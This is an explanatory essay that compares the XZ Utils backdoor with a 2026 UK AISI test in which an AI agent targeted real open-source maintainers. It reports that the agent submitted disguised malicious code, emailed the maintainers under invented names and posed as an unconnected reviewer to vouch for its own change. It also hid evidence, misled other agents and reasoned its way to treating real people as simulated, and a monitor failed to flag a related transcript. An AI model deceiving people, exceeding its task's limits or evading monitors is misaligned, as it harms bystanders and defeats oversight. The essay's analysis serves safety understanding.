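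In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version of XZ Utils with a hidden way into the computers that ran it. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logging in to a machine took about half a second longer than expected. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published a warning on 29 March. By then the harmful version had reached test editions of several Linux systems, but few of the editions that businesses use.

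Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. The people who complained had almost no other presence online and disappeared after Collin began sharing control, so investigators generally suspect that the same attacker invented them. If so, they were false social proof, which made it look as if the community had run out of patience when Collin may have been hearing from one person.

Collin never knowingly accepted bad code. He shared the job with someone who had been doing part of it well for about a year, which is how volunteer projects normally find new maintainers. Once Jia Tan could approve changes, the attacker no longer had to persuade anyone to accept the harmful code. The complaints may have hurried Collin, but he might have promoted such a useful helper without them.

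### An invented reviewer

UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, describes a test in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. The institute ran the test 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, it counted a total of 19 actions that agents took on the live internet, outside the exercise, and aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the 10 runs to the company's own model, Mythos 5.

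| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort over 34.5 hours, so they should not be counted as 19 attempts to deceive someone. The agent, running on Mythos 5, had searched the internet for words connected with the exercise and found an unrelated project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* explains that coincidental matches led the agent to treat two real developers as targets.

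The agent researched the maintainers, created several accounts, and proposed a change that it presented as a fix for a crash but that contained hidden malicious code. The agent emailed both maintainers under invented names. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*, it switched to Danish for a maintainer who spoke the language.

Then a member of the public became suspicious, opened the code in an isolated environment and posted a warning that it was malware. Willison (2026) reproduces the exchange from the institute's technical report. Using the account that had proposed the change, the agent denied that the code downloaded or ran anything. It then used another account to pose as an unconnected programmer who had reviewed the code and found no malware. From the original account, it thanked this reviewer for the "independent verification". A summary of the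 agent's reasoning shows it planned to delay the review by a few minutes "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated".

The agent also changed its story. After the denial, it replaced the malicious code with a new version and publicly claimed to have corrected an accident. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that the agent also rewrote the history of its change to remove the evidence. The agent considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code.

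A maintainer who can't check everything wants a second opinion from someone with no stake, and the invented reviewer seemed to offer one. The thanks made the two accounts look like strangers. The hoax caller in Kentucky had done something similar when he claimed to have the store manager on another line. In both cases, checking with a second person gave no protection because the attacker was playing both people. The agent also tried this on other AI agents, leaving them a message that its change already had approval and only needed to be added to the project.

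In other tests that summer, at OpenAI and Anthropic, AI agents had broken into real systems, but the institute noted that those incidents had not involved deceiving people.

### How much the test conditions explain

The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous requests, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. The public can't buy the models in that form. Nobody had told the agents to stay off the internet or to avoid social engineering. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its limits.

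The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks that talk of an AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incident. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American for its article *AI agents went rogue again*. That is fair about the hacking, but a security tester hired by a company to break into its network would not usually assume that the job includes lying to an unrelated volunteer. The faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation either, since agents sometimes behaved this way when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. Switching off a filter removes an obstacle but doesn't give the agent a reason to deceive anyone.

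Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety group Apollo Research, told the magazine that companies have enormous commercial incentives to prevent such behaviour and still can't. According to The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman has suggested that the behaviour comes from training models on hacking exercises that reward only success. When a model recognises a similar exercise, it may pursue success single-mindedly, without the restraint it learned in other settings.

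### Whether the agent took the people for real

In August the institute could not say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. At one point the agent reasoned that "GitHub is genuinely real", yet it seems to have concluded that these developers were part of the exercise, and it called them "personas". If it did treat them as fictional, its position was like that of Martin Orne's students, who threw what looked like acid at a man because they trusted the scientists to have made it safe.

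Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took a summary of the agent's work from just before it submitted the malicious code and added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either let the model continue in a simulation with no internet connection or asked it directly about the maintainer.

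After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would do harm and was outside the exercise. But when left to continue, it attacked in every sample, even after 16 additions. When the researchers also inserted a section that said "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models. The Amsterdam letter experiment found a similar gap between what some students said they would do and what others did. The comparison is cleaner with AI models, because researchers can put copies of one model in exactly the same position, question some and let the others carry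 on.

One possible reason is that the question raises a subject the model would not otherwise have considered. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any reasoning about real harm. Researchers who study ethical fading in people face the same difficulty. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest another reason: training a model to behave well may work better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks.

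When Mythos 5 did consider whether the maintainer was real, it often reasoned badly. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Human programmers use such assistants too, so the file was no evidence either way. The researchers compiled 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, and every one favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Careless mistakes would sometimes have favoured the opposite conclusion, so the researchers suspect "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue. In Bandura's account of moral disengagement, people do much the same, especially when they stop seeing a victim as a person.

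These experiments call for some caution because the new settings really were simulations. A model that identified them as simulations was right, and it might have picked up on clues that the researchers hadn't noticed. They excluded GPT-6 Astra from this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often. The added facts also appeared in a summary that otherwise described a half-finished attack. Limits on a task would normally appear in the instructions, where a model might give them more weight.

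### Anthropic's response

In its first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic called for "a broader conversation" about how to test capable agents safely. The company was more direct about its own models by the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which attributes this incident and three others to poor security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic asked outside testers to state in every prompt what the model may and may not do, confirm that each task has a solution, and monitor runs as they happen.

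Anthropic's assessment of the AISI incident, published in October, called the use of fake identities against the maintainer "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026).

Anthropic built the model and the institute designed the test, so each had something at stake in its own investigation. They also shared and discussed their findings while they worked. The institute said it was giving the transcripts to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for an independent review.

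### Two years against a day and a half

| | XZ Utils | The AISI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | More than two years before the harmful release | 34.5 hours |
| Trust built | A long record of useful work | None, since the accounts were new |
| Pressure | Complaints to a tired volunteer, apparently from several users | Emails under invented names and a false review |
| What the attacker wanted from the maintainer | A share of control | Approval of one change |
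| Who raised the alarm | An engineer who noticed slow logins | A member of the public who tested the code |
| Outcome | The maintainer shared control, and the code reached test editions | The maintainer refused the code |

The agent asked the maintainer to trust it, but its contribution was the malicious change itself, so he had no record of good work to weigh against the warning. The false review also came too late. It might have reassured him before anyone had raised a doubt, but after a public accusation of malware, praise from an unknown account could easily have looked like part of the fraud. Jia Tan's apparent supporters, by contrast, never had to defend any code. They complained about real delays, and Collin could not easily tell fake impatient users from genuine ones.

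Some human attackers have been equally hasty. In April 2024 the OpenJS Foundation, which supports widely used web software, reported receiving a series of emails urging it to make the sender a maintainer of one of its projects, even though the sender had done little work on it. The foundation refused. The agent may therefore have failed more because it was hasty than because it was an AI.

The comparison can't settle that, because the cases differ in almost every way. The sample is also skewed. People hear about a fraud carried out patiently when somebody uncovers it, and a maintainer who rejects a clumsy one may never mention it. The institute, by contrast, had a complete record of what its agents did.

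In both cases the alarm came from an outsider who looked at what the software did, without having to judge whether anyone was lying. The XZ Utils discovery was fortunate, because a less curious engineer might have ignored a half-second delay. UK AISI likewise wrote that several of its agents' attempts came close to succeeding, and that human vigilance had stopped them where no technical barrier reliably would have.

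### Ability and inclination

The agent could clearly plan a deception, run several identities and adjust its story when challenged, without human help. One refusal is very little evidence of whether it could fool a careful maintainer, because even an attacker who succeeded half the time would fail on a first attempt half the time.

A low success rate might not be reassuring, because an agent can approach far more people than a human attacker can. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be about 87% (1 − 0.99^200). The 1% is only an illustration, and maintainers who warned one another would lower the odds. The incident also didn't test whether an agent could do what Jia Tan did and contribute honest work for two years before attacking.

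The incident is better evidence of inclination, since even a failed attempt shows what the model was inclined to do. Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise in 9 of 43 runs (21%), but that rate isn't reliable even for this test. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. The test's faulty instructions probably raised the number as well. In ordinary use, where nobody has asked for a cyberattack and the filters are on, the rate could be far lower.

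Simulations allow a fairer comparison between models. After separate incidents it disclosed in July, Anthropic built a hacking exercise that could not be solved within the permitted limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models attacked only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. It is unclear whether they would have held back if the targets had been real people, or found a reason to call those people simulated too.

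Reading a model's reasoning may not resolve the question. In one of those July incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public site while repeatedly stating that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later gave the transcript to an AI monitor designed to catch reckless behaviour. The monitor accepted the explanation and did not flag the transcript.
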